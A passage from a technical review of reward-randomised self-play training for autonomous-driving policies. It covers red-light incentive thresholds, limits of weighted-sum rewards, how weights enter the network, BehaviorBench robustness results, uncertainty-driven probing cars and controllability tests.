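In the earlier example of a nine-second wait, the car ran the light when its penalty was below about 0.028. The same comparison works for any wait. Let $G$ be the discounted value of everything ahead of the car if it goes now, and let $k$ be the number of steps it would have to wait. Going now on red is worth $G - w$ and waiting is worth $\gamma^k G$, so the car should run the light when

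$$w < (1 - \gamma^k)\, G$$

The table gives this threshold for Gigaflow's discount factor of 0.999 and its steps of 0.3 seconds. In the third column, the car has one goal worth 1 just beyond the light. In the last column, the rewards ahead are worth 3 in total, as they might be for a car with several waypoints close together.

| Wait | Steps | Threshold for $G = 1$ | Threshold for $G = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
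| 10 seconds | 33 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| 30 seconds | 100 | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| 60 seconds | 200 | 0.18 | 0.54 |
| 2 minutes | 400 | 0.33 | 0.99 |

These values are illustrative because they assume an empty junction and a known wait. Gigaflow draws the stop-line weight uniformly between 0 and 1, so each threshold is also the share of drivers that should run the light. That share is 3% for a ten-second wait with one goal ahead. For a two-minute wait with $G = 3$, it is nearly all drivers, including those whose weights should make them law-abiding.

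Cross traffic changes the calculation. Suppose going on red carries a probability $p$ of a crash that also ends the trip. The car should then go only if

$$w + p\,(G + w_c + 0.1v) < (1 - \gamma^k)\, G$$

where $w_c$ is its collision weight and $v$ its speed. At 10 m/s, with $G = 1$ and a collision weight of 1.5, a crash costs 3.5 in total. For a ten-second wait, a crash risk above 0.9% is enough to make the car stop, even if its stop-line weight is zero. With a collision weight of 0 the limit rises to 1.6%, and with a weight of 3 it falls to 0.7%. So running red lights depends on at least two weights, and a developer who lowers only the stop-line weight gets a driver that runs lights when the junction looks clear.

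Because discounting makes drivers impatient, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues limited red lights in training to ten seconds. A typical light in their simulator stays red for between 0.3 and 10 seconds, and a car waiting at it has a little over three seconds left on average. For a single goal, the car then has an incentive to run the light only if its stop-line weight is below about 0.01, so the cap limits this incentive to the lowest weights.

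Real red lights often last longer than ten seconds. The team found that its policy also waits at much longer ones in the benchmarks, and attributes this to the policy being reactive. The policy has no memory or countdown, so its response to a red light does not depend on how long the car has already waited. The same lack of memory could keep a car waiting at a signal that is stuck on red.

A discount factor closer to 1 would also reduce impatience. At 0.9999 per step, a one-minute wait would reduce the value of a goal worth 1 by only 0.02. But the critic would then have to predict rewards much further ahead, which is harder to learn in traffic because other drivers' choices soon make the future uncertain.

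### What a weighted sum cannot express

Multi-objective reinforcement learning deals with problems that have several objectives, such as speed, safety and comfort. Each policy has a separate expected return for each objective instead of a single overall return. One policy dominates another if it does at least as well on every objective and better on at least one. The policies that no other policy dominates form the Pareto frontier, and each represents a different trade-off between the objectives.

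Giving each objective a weight and adding them up is the simplest way to pick a point on this frontier, and the ratios between the weights determine which point it is. But a weighted sum can miss some trade-offs altogether. Suppose a car can cross a city district in three ways:

| Behaviour | Trip time | Near misses per 100 trips |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 60 seconds | 0 |
| Normal | 50 seconds | 6 |
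| Aggressive | 40 seconds | 10 |

None of them dominates another, so all three are on the frontier. Now suppose we minimise the trip time plus $w$ times the number of near misses. This total is 60 for cautious driving, $50 + 6w$ for normal driving and $40 + 10w$ for aggressive driving. Normal driving beats cautious driving only if $w$ is below 1.67, and beats aggressive driving only if $w$ is above 2.5. No value of $w$ satisfies both, so normal driving is never the best choice. As $w$ falls past 2, the best behaviour changes directly from cautious to aggressive.

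No weight makes normal driving the best choice, because on a chart of time against near misses it lies above the straight line between the other two behaviours. This dent makes the frontier non-convex, and optimising a weighted sum can only select points on the frontier's outer hull. If normal driving had 4 near misses instead of 6, it would be the best choice for every $w$ between 1.67 and 2.5.

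A developer who wants a normal style between two working extremes may find that no setting of the weights produces it. Weighted sums lose nothing, however, if only long-run averages matter and policies may randomise. For example, a policy that tossed a coin before each trip to choose between cautious and aggressive driving would average 50 seconds and 5 near misses, which are better averages than normal driving achieves. But a passenger would hardly accept this as moderate driving, because the policy would still drive recklessly on about half of its trips.

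Changing the reward terms can remove this limitation, but better training or a larger network would not. In Gigaflow, for example, moving the preferred lane position makes a car keep half a metre to the left of the lane centre, which no positive weight on distance from the centre would do. A developer could similarly give each driver a preferred following distance, or make the penalty for near misses rise more steeply as their number grows.

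Weights also cannot express a hard limit, such as at most one collision in a million kilometres. A higher collision weight lowers the collision rate, but the rate also depends on the traffic and the rest of the reward. The developer has to set the weight, measure the rate and adjust the weight if the rate is too high.

### How the weights enter the network

The simplest design is concatenation, which joins the weights to the other inputs in one list. Gigaflow joins them to the outputs of its encoder networks. *Pictura* compresses the weights and three goal waypoints into 64 numbers, which make up a sixth of the input to the main network. *TerraZero* adds the weights to the description of the car itself, and for its vehicle-only policy, 19 of the 38 numbers in that description are reward parameters.

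The inputs also need a common scale. Raw collision weights go up to 3 and reversing weights only to 0.0075, so the network might barely register changes in the second. *TerraZero* maps each weight's training range onto the interval from −1 to 1:

$$\hat{w} = 2\,\frac{w - w_{\min}}{w_{\max} - w_{\min}} - 1$$

The formula maps a collision weight of 1.5 to 0 and a weight of 3 to 1. It doesn't limit its output, so if a developer set the weight to 6 for extra caution, the network would receive a 3. That value never occurred in training, so the network's response would be an extrapolation.

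Concatenation has a possible weakness. In the first layer that combines the scene $x$ with the weights, each unit computes something like

$$h = \sigma(Ax + Bw + c)$$

where $A$, $B$ and $c$ are learned and $\sigma$ is a simple non-linear function. The weights shift the unit's input by the same amount in every scene. But a stop-line weight should matter a great deal in front of a red light and not at all on an empty highway, so the network has to build this interaction out of its non-linear functions and later layers. It can learn to do so, but has to spend capacity and training on it.

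Feature-wise linear modulation (FiLM), a technique that researchers first used to answer questions about images, builds the interaction in. A small network turns the weights into a multiplier and an offset for every unit of a layer:

$$h' = a(w) \odot h + b(w)$$

The symbol $\odot$ means that each unit gets its own multiplier. If a unit responds to a red light ahead, a low stop-line weight can suppress it with a multiplier close to zero, and a high weight can amplify it. FiLM adds parameters and some computation, and large multipliers can make training unstable.

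All the self-play systems compared here use concatenation, so their results do not show whether FiLM would make driving styles easier to control. Concatenation takes little compute, which matters when a network has to choose actions for millions of vehicles at once. A network with any of these designs can also fail to respond to a weight that has little effect on the return. Switching between two reversing weights might change the return by 0.02 in an episode where a single crash lowers it by 3, so the learning signal for that weight is weak.

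### The same ranges in later systems

Three systems from 2026, *Pictura*, *TerraZero* and *TerraTransfer*, adopted most of Gigaflow's reward. *TerraTransfer* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a policy by self-play in the TerraZero simulator and then taught a camera-based network to match it. The table compares the systems' settings for vehicles.

| | Cusumano-Towner and colleagues | *Pictura* | *TerraZero* | Xiong and colleagues |
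|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision and off-road weights | 0–3 each | 0–3 each | 0–3 each | 0–3 each |
| Comfort weight | 0–0.1 | 0–0.1 | 0–0.1 | 0–0.1 |
| Red-light penalty | 0–1 | 0–1, and the vehicle halts for the rest of the episode | 3 + 0.1 × speed, not randomised | None listed |
| Added weight | None | Speeding, 0–1 | A separate stop-line penalty of 5, not randomised | Lane changes, 0–0.1 |
| Length of a step | 0.3 s | 0.1 s | 0.1 s | 0.1 s |

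Gigaflow and *Pictura* use nearly identical ranges of reward weights but produce different drivers. In *Pictura*, a vehicle that runs a red light stops where it is and earns no more goal rewards. Going on red is then worth $-w$ instead of $G - w$, while waiting is still worth $\gamma^k G$. Even a driver with a stop-line weight of zero should wait, as long as its future rewards outweigh its future penalties. Varying the weight from 0 to 1, the same range as in Gigaflow, therefore has little effect on whether drivers run red lights.

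*TerraZero* reaches a similar result by setting the red-light penalty to at least 3. Delaying a goal worth 1 can lose an agent at most 1 in reward, so running a red light to reach a single goal is never worthwhile. *TerraZero* also randomises the reward weights of pedestrians and cyclists separately. Cyclists' collision weights lie between 1 and 3, so none are close to zero, and cyclists have an extra weight for keeping to the edge of the lane.

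Randomising a reward weight varies driving style only if the best behaviour changes within the range of weights, so a wide range does not guarantee variety. The speeding penalty in *Pictura* applies at every step in which a car exceeds the limit by more than 2 m/s. With an average weight of 0.5 and ten steps per second, one second of speeding adds up to a penalty of 5. Driving at 16 m/s instead of 14 m/s gains only about 0.00014 per step from reaching a goal worth 1 sooner. Only drivers with a weight below that figure, roughly one in 7,000, gain from speeding. The rest do best by not speeding, whether their weight is 0.1 or 0.9. A useful range for this term would be thousands of times narrower.

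Step length also matters because the comfort penalty applies once per step. The same weight therefore gives three times as large a penalty per second in *Pictura* and *TerraZero* as in Gigaflow. *TerraZero* also changes the lane-alignment formula to penalise any angle between the car and its lane. At the lowest weight, and without the speed-related part, its penalty per second for driving against the traffic is about 30 times that in Gigaflow.

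The discount factor has the largest effect. *Pictura* uses the same discount factor as Gigaflow, 0.999 per step, but its steps are a third as long, so a future reward loses half its value in 69 seconds instead of 208. Xiong and colleagues use 0.99 with steps of 0.1 seconds, so a reward loses half its value in seven seconds. Their policy can still learn to reach its goals, which are only 20 to 100 m away, but it has a much stronger incentive to reach them quickly.

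Suppose a car can take a gap in traffic now or wait three seconds for a safe one. Its only goal is just ahead and worth 1, its collision weight is 1.5 and its speed is 10 m/s, so a crash that ends the trip reduces its total reward by 3.5. With Gigaflow's discounting, waiting reduces the reward by about 0.01, so the car should take the gap if the risk of a crash is below 0.3%. With the discounting in *Pictura*, the limit is 0.8%. With that of Xiong and colleagues, waiting reduces the reward by 0.26 and the limit is 7%. With the same collision weight, a car using Xiong and colleagues' discounting should therefore accept about 26 times as much risk as one using Gigaflow's.

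## What mixed traffic does for the policy trained in it

A driving policy has to learn from experience how likely a crash is when it takes a gap in traffic, and in self-play that experience comes from the other cars in the simulation. Randomised reward weights change how those cars behave, so the policy learns to cope with a range of driving styles as well as to drive in them.

### Why copies are too easy to drive among

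Suppose a car could cross a junction just ahead of another car that still has time to brake. If all drivers are copies with the same weights, the other car may brake every time. Crossing then carries no risk, and waiting three seconds would reduce the discounted reward by about 0.01, so the policy learns to always cross.

Suppose one driver in a hundred does not brake. With the crash penalty of 3.5 from the earlier example, the average penalty for going is 0.035, so the policy should wait. This small minority of drivers reverses the best choice if the policy cannot identify them.

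Copies can also settle on arbitrary habits. When two cars meet at a narrow gap, letting the car on the left go first works as well as the opposite rule. A population of copies can adopt either rule and never crash, so they get no sign in training that other drivers might follow the opposite one.

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues argue that hidden reward weights make such habits unreliable. Their policy has to deal with cars that keep to one side of the lane, change lanes often, drive aggressively or combine these behaviours.

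This argument has a limit, because every Gigaflow driver uses the same network. Varying the weights changes what a driver is rewarded for, but not what it detects or how quickly it reacts, and drivers with different weights can still share a habit in how they handle narrow gaps. Varied weights also don't reproduce distracted drivers, such as someone looking at a phone, because distracted driving is poor driving under any set of weights.

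### Drivers that make mistakes

Gigaflow therefore adds some deliberately faulty drivers. Up to 5% of the vehicles occasionally fail to detect other vehicles, to simulate inattention and blind spots. Up to 10% brake sharply at arbitrary moments and then resume normal driving, like someone who stops without warning or stays put when the light turns green. The aim is to train a policy that drives defensively and can stay safe without relying on others to cooperate.

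Between these lapses, the same policy controls the faulty vehicles and all the others, and it has no input that marks them as faulty, so other drivers cannot recognise them in advance. If 5% of drivers were blind a tenth of the time, one encounter in 200 would involve a driver who could not see the other car. Even then, the average penalty for going in the junction example would be 0.0175, still more than the penalty for waiting.

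Cusumano-Towner and colleagues leave the faulty vehicles' experience out of the training data. PPO's update assumes that the policy chose its actions from what it observed, but the policy does not choose a forced emergency stop. A blind vehicle's data would also be misleading because it would include crashes on roads that looked empty, and the policy might learn to drive too cautiously on roads that are actually empty.

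### BehaviorBench: one policy, eight kinds of traffic

If copies of a policy are poor training partners, a policy trained only with them should do worse among vehicles that drive differently. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2026) introduces BehaviorBench, a benchmark to measure this. It runs in PufferDrive and puts one ego vehicle into recorded Waymo scenes, while a traffic model chosen by the tester drives the other vehicles. Pedestrians and cyclists follow their recorded paths, and there are no traffic lights or stop signs.

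The benchmark has two sets of 1,000 scenes, one chosen at random and the other made up of the scenes with the highest interactivity scores. The score is a weighted sum that rises with the number of vehicles whose paths cross the ego vehicle's, the time spent less than three seconds from a collision, braking and steering close to others, the amount of nearby traffic, and the distance to the goal. It is halved if the recorded driver could reach the goal without a turn or lane change.

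A drive's result is

$$\text{score} = \underbrace{(1 - C)(1 - R)\,D}_{0 \text{ or } 1} \times \left(0.5\,S_{\text{align}} + 0.3\,S_{\text{centre}} + 0.2\,S_{\text{comfort}}\right)$$

where $C$ is 1 after an at-fault collision, $R$ is 1 if the car left the road, and $D$ is 1 if it reached its destination. One failure makes the whole score zero. Otherwise the score measures how well the car followed the lane's direction, how close it stayed to the centre and how smoothly it drove. A collision is at fault if, for example, the ego vehicle drives into something ahead of it or hits another vehicle while changing lanes.

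The eight traffic models are:

- rule-driven cars that follow the Intelligent Driver Model
- an unconditioned self-play policy, with a simple reward for reaching the goal and penalties for collisions and leaving the road
- SMART, a network that imitates recorded drivers
- log replay
- a reward-conditioned policy on an aggressive setting
- the same policy on a normal setting
- the same policy on a cautious setting
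- a mixture of those three settings

The unconditioned policy also served as an ego driver. It had trained for 100 billion steps among copies of itself.

| Traffic around the self-play policy | At-fault collisions, interactive scenes | At-fault collisions, random scenes | Goals reached, interactive scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own copies | 0.5% | 0.3% | 96.9% |
| Intelligent Driver Model | 4.0% | 1.4% | 80.2% |
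| SMART | 4.6% | 1.7% | 81.5% |
| Log replay | 21.2% | 9.5% | 63.7% |
| Aggressive setting | 3.6% | 0.9% | 79.3% |
| Normal setting | 5.0% | 1.7% | 73.7% |
| Cautious setting | 5.1% | 3.3% | 69.6% |
| Mixture of settings | 5.0% | 2.1% | 73.3% |

In the interactive scenes, the policy caused a collision in 5 of 1,000 drives among copies of itself and in 40 of 1,000 among rule-driven cars. Distelzweig and colleagues also tested versions of the policy saved at intervals during training. Collisions with copies stayed near zero throughout, while collisions with rule-driven cars remained about ten times as frequent and did not steadily decline with more training.

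They repeated the test with a richer reward modelled on Gigaflow's. This reward included terms such as comfort and lane position but kept every weight fixed. The gap widened, so a more detailed reward does not by itself prepare a policy for unfamiliar agents.

Some of the gap comes from the traffic, though. Self-play cars are easier for other planners to drive among too, presumably because they get out of the way. SMART had never trained with self-play cars, yet it caused collisions in 3.5% of interactive scenes among them and 14.3% among rule-driven cars. The eightfold difference for the self-play policy therefore overstates how much it had adapted to its own copies.

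Log replay gives clearer evidence of overfitting. Replayed cars never give way, so a policy that has learned to rely on others yielding will fail badly among them. The self-play policy hit replayed cars in 21.2% of the interactive scenes, 42 times its rate among copies of itself. SMART hit them in 8.7%, about 2.5 times its rate among self-play cars. However, SMART reached fewer goals, 46.4% against the self-play policy's 63.7%, so it was also at risk less often.

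### Cautious traffic is hard to drive in

Most planners scored lowest among cautious drivers, not aggressive ones. The table gives scores out of 100 on the interactive scenes. PDM is a rule-based planner that compares 15 lane-following proposals and follows the best one. Distelzweig and colleagues built a hybrid of PDM and the self-play policy.

| Ego driver | Rule-driven traffic | Self-play copies | Log replay | Aggressive | Cautious |
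|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligent Driver Model | 15.1 | 20.6 | 12.2 | 11.2 | 5.4 |
| PDM | 24.1 | 29.2 | 20.7 | 20.8 | 8.4 |
| SMART | 28.1 | 33.8 | 38.3 | 23.7 | 10.0 |
| Self-play policy | 45.1 | 59.5 | 37.1 | 46.5 | 40.1 |
| Hybrid | 57.1 | 74.0 | 52.4 | 53.2 | 39.1 |

Cautious cars block the road. In one scene, one waits at the entrance to a junction for the entire drive to let others pass, whereas the recorded driver went straight across. PDM cannot change lanes, so it gets stuck behind such cars. It reached its goal in 8.7% of the interactive scenes with cautious traffic, compared with 24.8% with rule-driven traffic.

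Collisions also increase. SMART caused a collision in 35.7% of interactive scenes among cautious drivers, twice its rate among aggressive ones. It learned from human drivers, who usually move off when the way is clear, and may have predicted that the car in front would do the same. In the random scenes, all five planners scored lowest in cautious traffic. In the interactive scenes, all but the self-play policy did, and that policy scored lowest against log replay.

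A policy therefore needs to train with drivers who wait when they could go, as well as with aggressive ones. A wide range of collision weights produces both kinds.

The hybrid reduces the failures left by training among copies, without changing the training itself. It uses PDM's proposals as long as at least one is acceptable. If none is, it simulates each of the self-play policy's eight most probable actions for a second and picks the best. This reduced at-fault collisions with rule-driven cars from 4.0% to 0.8%, and with replayed cars from 21.2% to 11.5%.

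### Does reward randomisation cause the robustness?

Gigaflow's policy copes well with road users it did not encounter in training. In 1,118 nuPlan scenes with rule-driven cars, it had 15 collisions, and Cusumano-Towner and colleagues attribute none of them to its driving. Nine came from sensor noise or from vehicles that appeared inside one another, four from pedestrians who kept walking, and two from other vehicles that ran red lights. In Waymax, it collided in 187 of 44,097 scenes (about 0.4%), compared with 4.6% for an imitation policy. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues judged only five of those 187 collisions to be both avoidable and the policy's fault.

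Defensive training did not make the policy overly cautious either. It scored 93.6 on nuPlan's progress measure, against 90.2 and 91.2 for the two next-best planners. The earlier figure of 17.5 years between incidents is not evidence on this question, because every other vehicle in that test was a copy of the policy on a safety-first setting.

These results show that the whole system works, but not which parts of it are responsible. Besides reward weights, Gigaflow varies the maps, the vehicles' size and handling, and the traffic lights. It removes a fifth of individual lights, disables all lights in a fifth of episodes, and sets 5% of the remaining lights to permanent green. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues say that this variety in the lights prevents overfitting. The policy also trains with noisy motion and with about half of its map points missing at random.

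An ablation, which means removing one component and training again, could separate these causes. The paper discusses only one ablation in detail, that of advantage filtering, which removes uninformative training steps. Without it, the policy levelled off at a lower score on a CARLA benchmark and ran out of time on up to 5% of its goals. A summary chart compares how other algorithmic features affect benchmark errors, but the paper draws no conclusion from it about reward randomisation.

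BehaviorBench comes closest to a direct comparison because it includes both an unconditioned and a conditioned policy. On its normal setting, the conditioned policy caused collisions in 3.7% of interactive scenes with rule-driven traffic, compared with 4.0% for the unconditioned policy. These results show no sign of a large effect from randomised weights at this scale, but the two policies also differ in other ways.

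| | Gigaflow | BehaviorBench, unconditioned | BehaviorBench, conditioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised numbers in the reward | 10 | None | 10 |
| Training steps | 1 trillion | 100 billion | 100 billion |
| Simulated driving time | About 9,500 years | About 320 years | About 320 years |
| Reward | Gigaflow's ten terms | Goal, collision, off-road | Gigaflow's terms without the stop line, plus speed and time to collision |
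| Actions | 12 changes in acceleration | 91 combinations of acceleration and steering | 99 changes in acceleration |
| Memory of earlier steps | No | Yes | Yes |

Only the conditioned policy loses reward for closing in on the car ahead too fast, which alone could lower its collision rate. Its actions also differ, which could raise or lower the rate. Distelzweig and colleagues give no matching figure for the conditioned policy driving among other conditioned policies, so it is unclear whether conditioning narrowed the gap between familiar and unfamiliar traffic.

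Comparisons across papers are even weaker. *CounterPlay* starts from a conditioned policy, while BehaviorBench's is unconditioned. The two also differ in reward, action space and training, any of which could explain a difference in their collision rates.

Distelzweig and colleagues describe reward conditioning as Gigaflow's answer to the overfitting they found. They add that it needs an enormous amount of training, and that the designer has to choose a distribution of reward weights instead of tuning the reward. Their explanation is plausible, but Gigaflow also trained for ten times as many steps and included faulty drivers, which could account for much of its robustness. The conditioned policies in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* did worse than Gigaflow on standard benchmarks, which suggests that conditioning alone is not sufficient.

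A clean test would train two ego drivers with the same fixed reward weights, one among copies of itself and the other among drivers with varied weights. Everything else, including the maps and the number of training steps, would stay the same, and both drivers would then be tested in traffic that neither had encountered in training. This would separate the benefit of training in varied traffic from the disadvantage of having to learn many driving styles in one network.

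### The diversity tax

A conditioned policy can drive substantially worse than an unconditioned one, even when its setting calls for normal driving. Marvi, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) call this the diversity tax in *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies*. One network has to represent many styles, and each gets only part of the training. The policy may also have learned to expect worse traffic than it meets in the test.

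The paper measured the performance lost to conditioning in PufferDrive, on 10,000 Waymo scenes in which each policy controlled all the vehicles. All methods trained for 1.5 billion steps, with four runs each. The unconditioned baseline reached its goal without a collision in 99.29% of cases by the paper's score. A Gigaflow-style version, with randomised weights for goals, collisions and leaving the road, scored 94.70%. Its collision rate was 4.6%, compared with 1.9% for the baseline.

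This result comes from an imitation of Gigaflow that has three random weights instead of ten random numbers and was trained for less than 1/600 as many steps. A network that must learn many driving styles plausibly needs more training to become good at any of them.

The paper also does not give the weights used to test the Gigaflow-style policy. A conditioned policy with a low collision weight should collide more often, because its reward penalises collisions less. To isolate the performance lost to conditioning, the test has to give the conditioned policy the same weights the baseline had in training. Dosovitskiy and Koltun's comparison in Doom did this and found a loss of about 6%. Conditioning therefore seems to reduce performance somewhat, but the 4.6-point loss in driving is a poor guide to the size of the reduction in a fully trained system.

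### Training some cars to confuse the others

Marvi and colleagues do not vary the driving reward. In each episode, half the cars are neutral and receive only the ordinary reward. The other half are probing cars, which earn extra reward when they make their neighbours less certain what to do. One network controls both kinds and receives each car's role as a single number, which is zero for neutral cars and up to 0.5 for probing ones.

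The method needs a measure of epistemic uncertainty, the part of a network's uncertainty that comes from lack of experience. To get it, the system switches off a random fifth of the units in one layer and computes the network's output, five times over. It then combines two kinds of disagreement between the passes:

$$U = \mathrm{sd}(V_1, \ldots, V_5) + \left( H\left[\tfrac{1}{5}\textstyle\sum_k \pi_k\right] - \tfrac{1}{5}\textstyle\sum_k H[\pi_k] \right)$$

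The first term is the spread of the critic's five value estimates. In the second, $\pi_k$ is the set of action probabilities from pass $k$, and $H$ is entropy, which is high when the probabilities are spread over many actions. If one pass puts almost all its probability on braking and another puts almost all of it on accelerating, their average is much more spread out than either, and the second term is large. If all five passes split the probability equally between braking and accelerating, the term is zero.

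A probing car $i$ earns the average change in uncertainty among its three nearest neighbours:

$$R_i = \frac{1}{3} \sum_{j \in N_3(i)} \left( U_j(t) - U_j(t-1) \right)$$

Because the rule rewards the change in a neighbour's confusion instead of its level, a car gains nothing by simply driving up to a neighbour that is already confused. A probing car loses the reward if the neighbour recovers, but it may be able to keep the reward by driving away first.

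As the neutral cars get used to one kind of disturbance, it no longer raises their uncertainty, so the probing cars have to find another. The extra reward starts only after 750 million steps of ordinary training and reaches full strength at one billion. When the policy is deployed, every car gets the neutral signal, and the uncertainty calculation is no longer needed.

Uncertainty identifies difficult situations. Marvi and colleagues sorted about 113,000 drives by uncertainty and counted a drive as a failure if the vehicle collided, left the road or did not finish. Vehicles failed in 1.0% of drives in the lowest tenth and 15.0% in the highest tenth.

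The main results compare the method with the unconditioned baseline. The policies were tested on nuPlan and Argoverse 2, another collection of recorded driving, without further training, and the surrounding vehicles replayed their recorded trajectories.

| Test | Score, baseline | Score, uncertainty-driven | Collisions, baseline | Collisions, uncertainty-driven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 99.29% | 99.41% | 1.92% | 2.25% |
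| nuPlan | 97.97% | 99.12% | 9.61% | 9.53% |
| Argoverse 2 | 78.03% | 82.39% | 9.66% | 9.84% |

The method gains more in score than it loses to added diversity. Conditioning a policy on a randomly assigned skill number instead scored 98.4% on Waymo, and conditioning it on a target level of randomness scored 98.3%, both below the baseline.

The collision results are less favourable. The collision rate rose on Waymo and hardly changed on the other two datasets. Marvi and colleagues define the score as the share of cases in which a vehicle reaches its goal without colliding. But if 9.53% of vehicles collided on nuPlan, at most 90.47% could have met that definition, not the reported 99.12%. The score must therefore leave out some of the collisions counted in the collision rate.

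The method thus mostly helps the policy reach its goals, with the share reached rising from 89.3% to 93.1% on Argoverse 2. Marvi and colleagues argue that a very cautious policy can avoid collisions by not going anywhere, and that their policy's extra collisions come from failed attempts to get through traffic. This is a fair defence of the policy's usefulness, but it does not make the policy safer.

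The ablations are better evidence of cause than the headline comparison. Randomly switching off units, without any probing cars, reduced the baseline's score from 99.29% to 98.50%. The full method scored 99.41%, so the probing scheme offset this loss and raised the score slightly above the baseline's. Without a role signal, the policy scored 99.18%, because it could not drive differently in its two roles. Probing cars were useful in moderation, with a score of 99.40% when they made up a quarter of the traffic but 99.04% when they made up three quarters.

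Feeding in the role signal through FiLM scored 99.41%, and concatenating it scored 99.35%. This difference is smaller than the variation between training runs, and the comparison tested only one role signal, so it does not show which design would work better for ten reward weights.

None of the three tests puts the policy among unfamiliar cars that react to it. The Waymo test uses copies of the policy on the neutral setting, and replayed cars do not react. Running the policy against BehaviorBench's eight traffic models would test more directly whether probing cars fix the overfitting that Distelzweig and colleagues found.

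### Other ways to vary the traffic

Cars that earn reward for causing trouble can produce situations that no driver could survive, which teach the policy little. *Learning to Drive via Asymmetric Self-Play* (2024) addressed this by rewarding a teacher for scenarios that it can solve but the student cannot, so each rewarded scenario has at least one known solution. A reward based on the neighbours' uncertainty offers no such guarantee, because an unavoidable crash may also make them uncertain.

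A different approach is to reward variety directly. Yasarla, Hegde and colleagues (2026), in *MAPLE*, did this for a model that drives from camera images. During training, the model predicts how a scene will develop in its own internal representation, without a simulator. Nearby vehicles react to the ego vehicle, and each is controlled by one of eight planners, which are separate output networks. A diversity reward is added to the rewards for safety and progress:

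$$D = \frac{1}{N(N-1)} \sum_{i \neq j} \left\lVert \Gamma(\tau_i) - \Gamma(\tau_j) \right\rVert_1$$

Here $N$ is the number of planners, $\tau_i$ is the trajectory from planner $i$, and $\Gamma$ summarises a trajectory by features such as average acceleration, jerk, shortest time to collision and lane-change timing. The reward is the average difference between these summaries.

Reward randomisation varies the drivers' incentives, but their behaviour may not differ as a result. In *Pictura*, for example, almost every driver obeys the speeding penalty. MAPLE's reward measures the behaviour itself, so planners that all drive alike earn nothing from it. The drawback is that a planner's number has no meaning in advance, whereas a developer can at least guess what a higher collision weight should do.

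Yasarla and colleagues trained versions with and without the diversity reward and tested them on 220 CARLA routes. The driving score combines route completion with penalties for traffic violations.

| Vehicles that the model controls in training | Driving score without the diversity reward | Driving score with it |
|---|---|---|
| Ego vehicle only, several planners | 81.8 | 82.6 |
| Ego vehicle and others, one shared planner | 82.1 | 84.1 |
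| Ego vehicle and others, several planners | 83.4 | 85.2 |

Because each row changes only the diversity reward, this is a more direct test of variety than any comparison between Gigaflow and BehaviorBench. The reward added about two points when the other vehicles could react. It also added 0.8 points when the model controlled only the ego vehicle and there was no reactive traffic to diversify. So perhaps one point of the two-point gain came from more varied traffic, and the rest from more varied practice for the ego vehicle. In the version with several planners, the share of routes completed successfully rose from 66.9% to 67.5%, or about one route in 220.

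## Whether behaviour follows the setting

A developer can give a trained policy any reward weights, but its driving may not change as intended. Controllability is the degree to which changing a setting changes behaviour as intended and in no other way. In driving studies so far, a car's speed and lane position follow the setting fairly closely. Collisions follow it only loosely, partly because they also depend on other drivers.

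### What a test of controllability measures

Let $m$ be something measurable about a drive $\tau$, such as the mean speed or the number of times the car leaves the road. Its average under a setting $w$ is

$$b_m(w) = \mathbb{E}\left[m(\tau) \mid w\right]$$

where the average covers scenes, traffic and random action choices. The effect of weight $k$ on this measure is the change when only that weight goes from a low value to a high one:

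$$\Delta_{m,k} = b_m(w \text{ with } w_k \text{ high}) - b_m(w \text{ with } w_k \text{ low})$$

A weight gives good control if it passes five checks:

- Behaviour changes when the weight changes, so $\Delta_{m,k}$ is clearly different from zero for the measure that the weight should affect.
- The change goes in the intended direction. A higher collision weight should mean fewer collisions.
- Behaviour keeps changing over a useful part of the training range, and not just at one end.
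- Other measures stay roughly the same. A comfort weight that also halves the speed is hard to use.
- The effect holds in all kinds of scene. An average can hide a weight that works on open roads and does nothing at junctions.

A fair comparison of two settings has to start both runs from the same situation. *CounterPlay* contains a procedure that would do this, although its purpose is to find ways out of failures. The simulator restores a saved moment, including every vehicle's memory, and reruns it with different style weights for one vehicle. That vehicle's goal, goal radius and deadline stay the same, as do the other vehicles' weights. The runs also share their random draws, because otherwise they could differ just by chance in which actions the policy sampled.

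The other vehicles react to whatever the car does differently, so the measured effect includes their responses. This is appropriate for predicting what happens in traffic, but it makes the change in the car's own behaviour harder to isolate.

### Event counts from the Tartu training run

*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, by Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen of the University of Tartu, checks whether randomised weights produced different drivers. Each training episode lasts 20 to 40 seconds and takes place in a 200 × 200 m area of a city map. The area contains 32 vehicles from the self-play population, a tenth of them parked at the start, as well as up to 48 stationary vehicles near the roadside and pedestrians who cross along fixed paths.

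The collision and off-road weights each range from 0 to 1, and every waypoint is worth 0.25. The penalty for either event is

$$w\,(1 + 0.1v)$$

where $v$ is the vehicle's speed in m/s. In Gigaflow the speed term is added to the weight, but here it multiplies the weight, which makes a big difference for careless drivers. With a weight of 0.05, a crash at 20 m/s costs a Tartu driver 0.15, less than it earns from a single waypoint. The same weight in Gigaflow gives a penalty of 2.05, about twice the reward for reaching a goal. The Tartu population thus includes drivers with almost no reason to avoid a fast crash, so its weights may have a stronger effect at the bottom of the range than Gigaflow's do.

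Sisask and colleagues recorded events during the last tenth of one training run and sorted them by the drivers' reward weights. The policy, a Transformer with 638,000 parameters, received these weights through FiLM and trained on 57 years of simulated driving.

Vehicles hit the road edge less often as their off-road weight rose to about 0.25, but further increases made no difference. Sisask and colleagues suggest that a driver gains little from hitting the road edge, so even a modest penalty is enough to prevent it.

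The off-road weight therefore works in the intended direction over only a quarter of its range. Because training draws it uniformly, three quarters of the draws produce the same off-road behaviour. The team drew half the lane-centring weights from the lowest tenth of their range. Sampling the off-road weight the same way would give the policy more practice where its behaviour changes.

Position in the lane followed its setting much more closely. Each driver has a preferred offset of up to 0.3 m to either side of the lane centre. The offsets recorded in training cluster tightly around the preferred ones, except near 0.3 m to the right, probably because the road edge leaves too little room.

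### Working out the collision rates

For collisions, the team sorted crashes by the weights of both vehicles. Drivers with a weight below 0.1 make up a tenth of the population, so both drivers have such a weight in 1% of pairs and at least one does in 19%. Pairs in which both weights were below 0.1 accounted for 8% of collisions. Sisask and colleagues also report that one of the vehicles had a weight below 0.1 in 49% of collisions. If this means at least one, the figures work out as follows:

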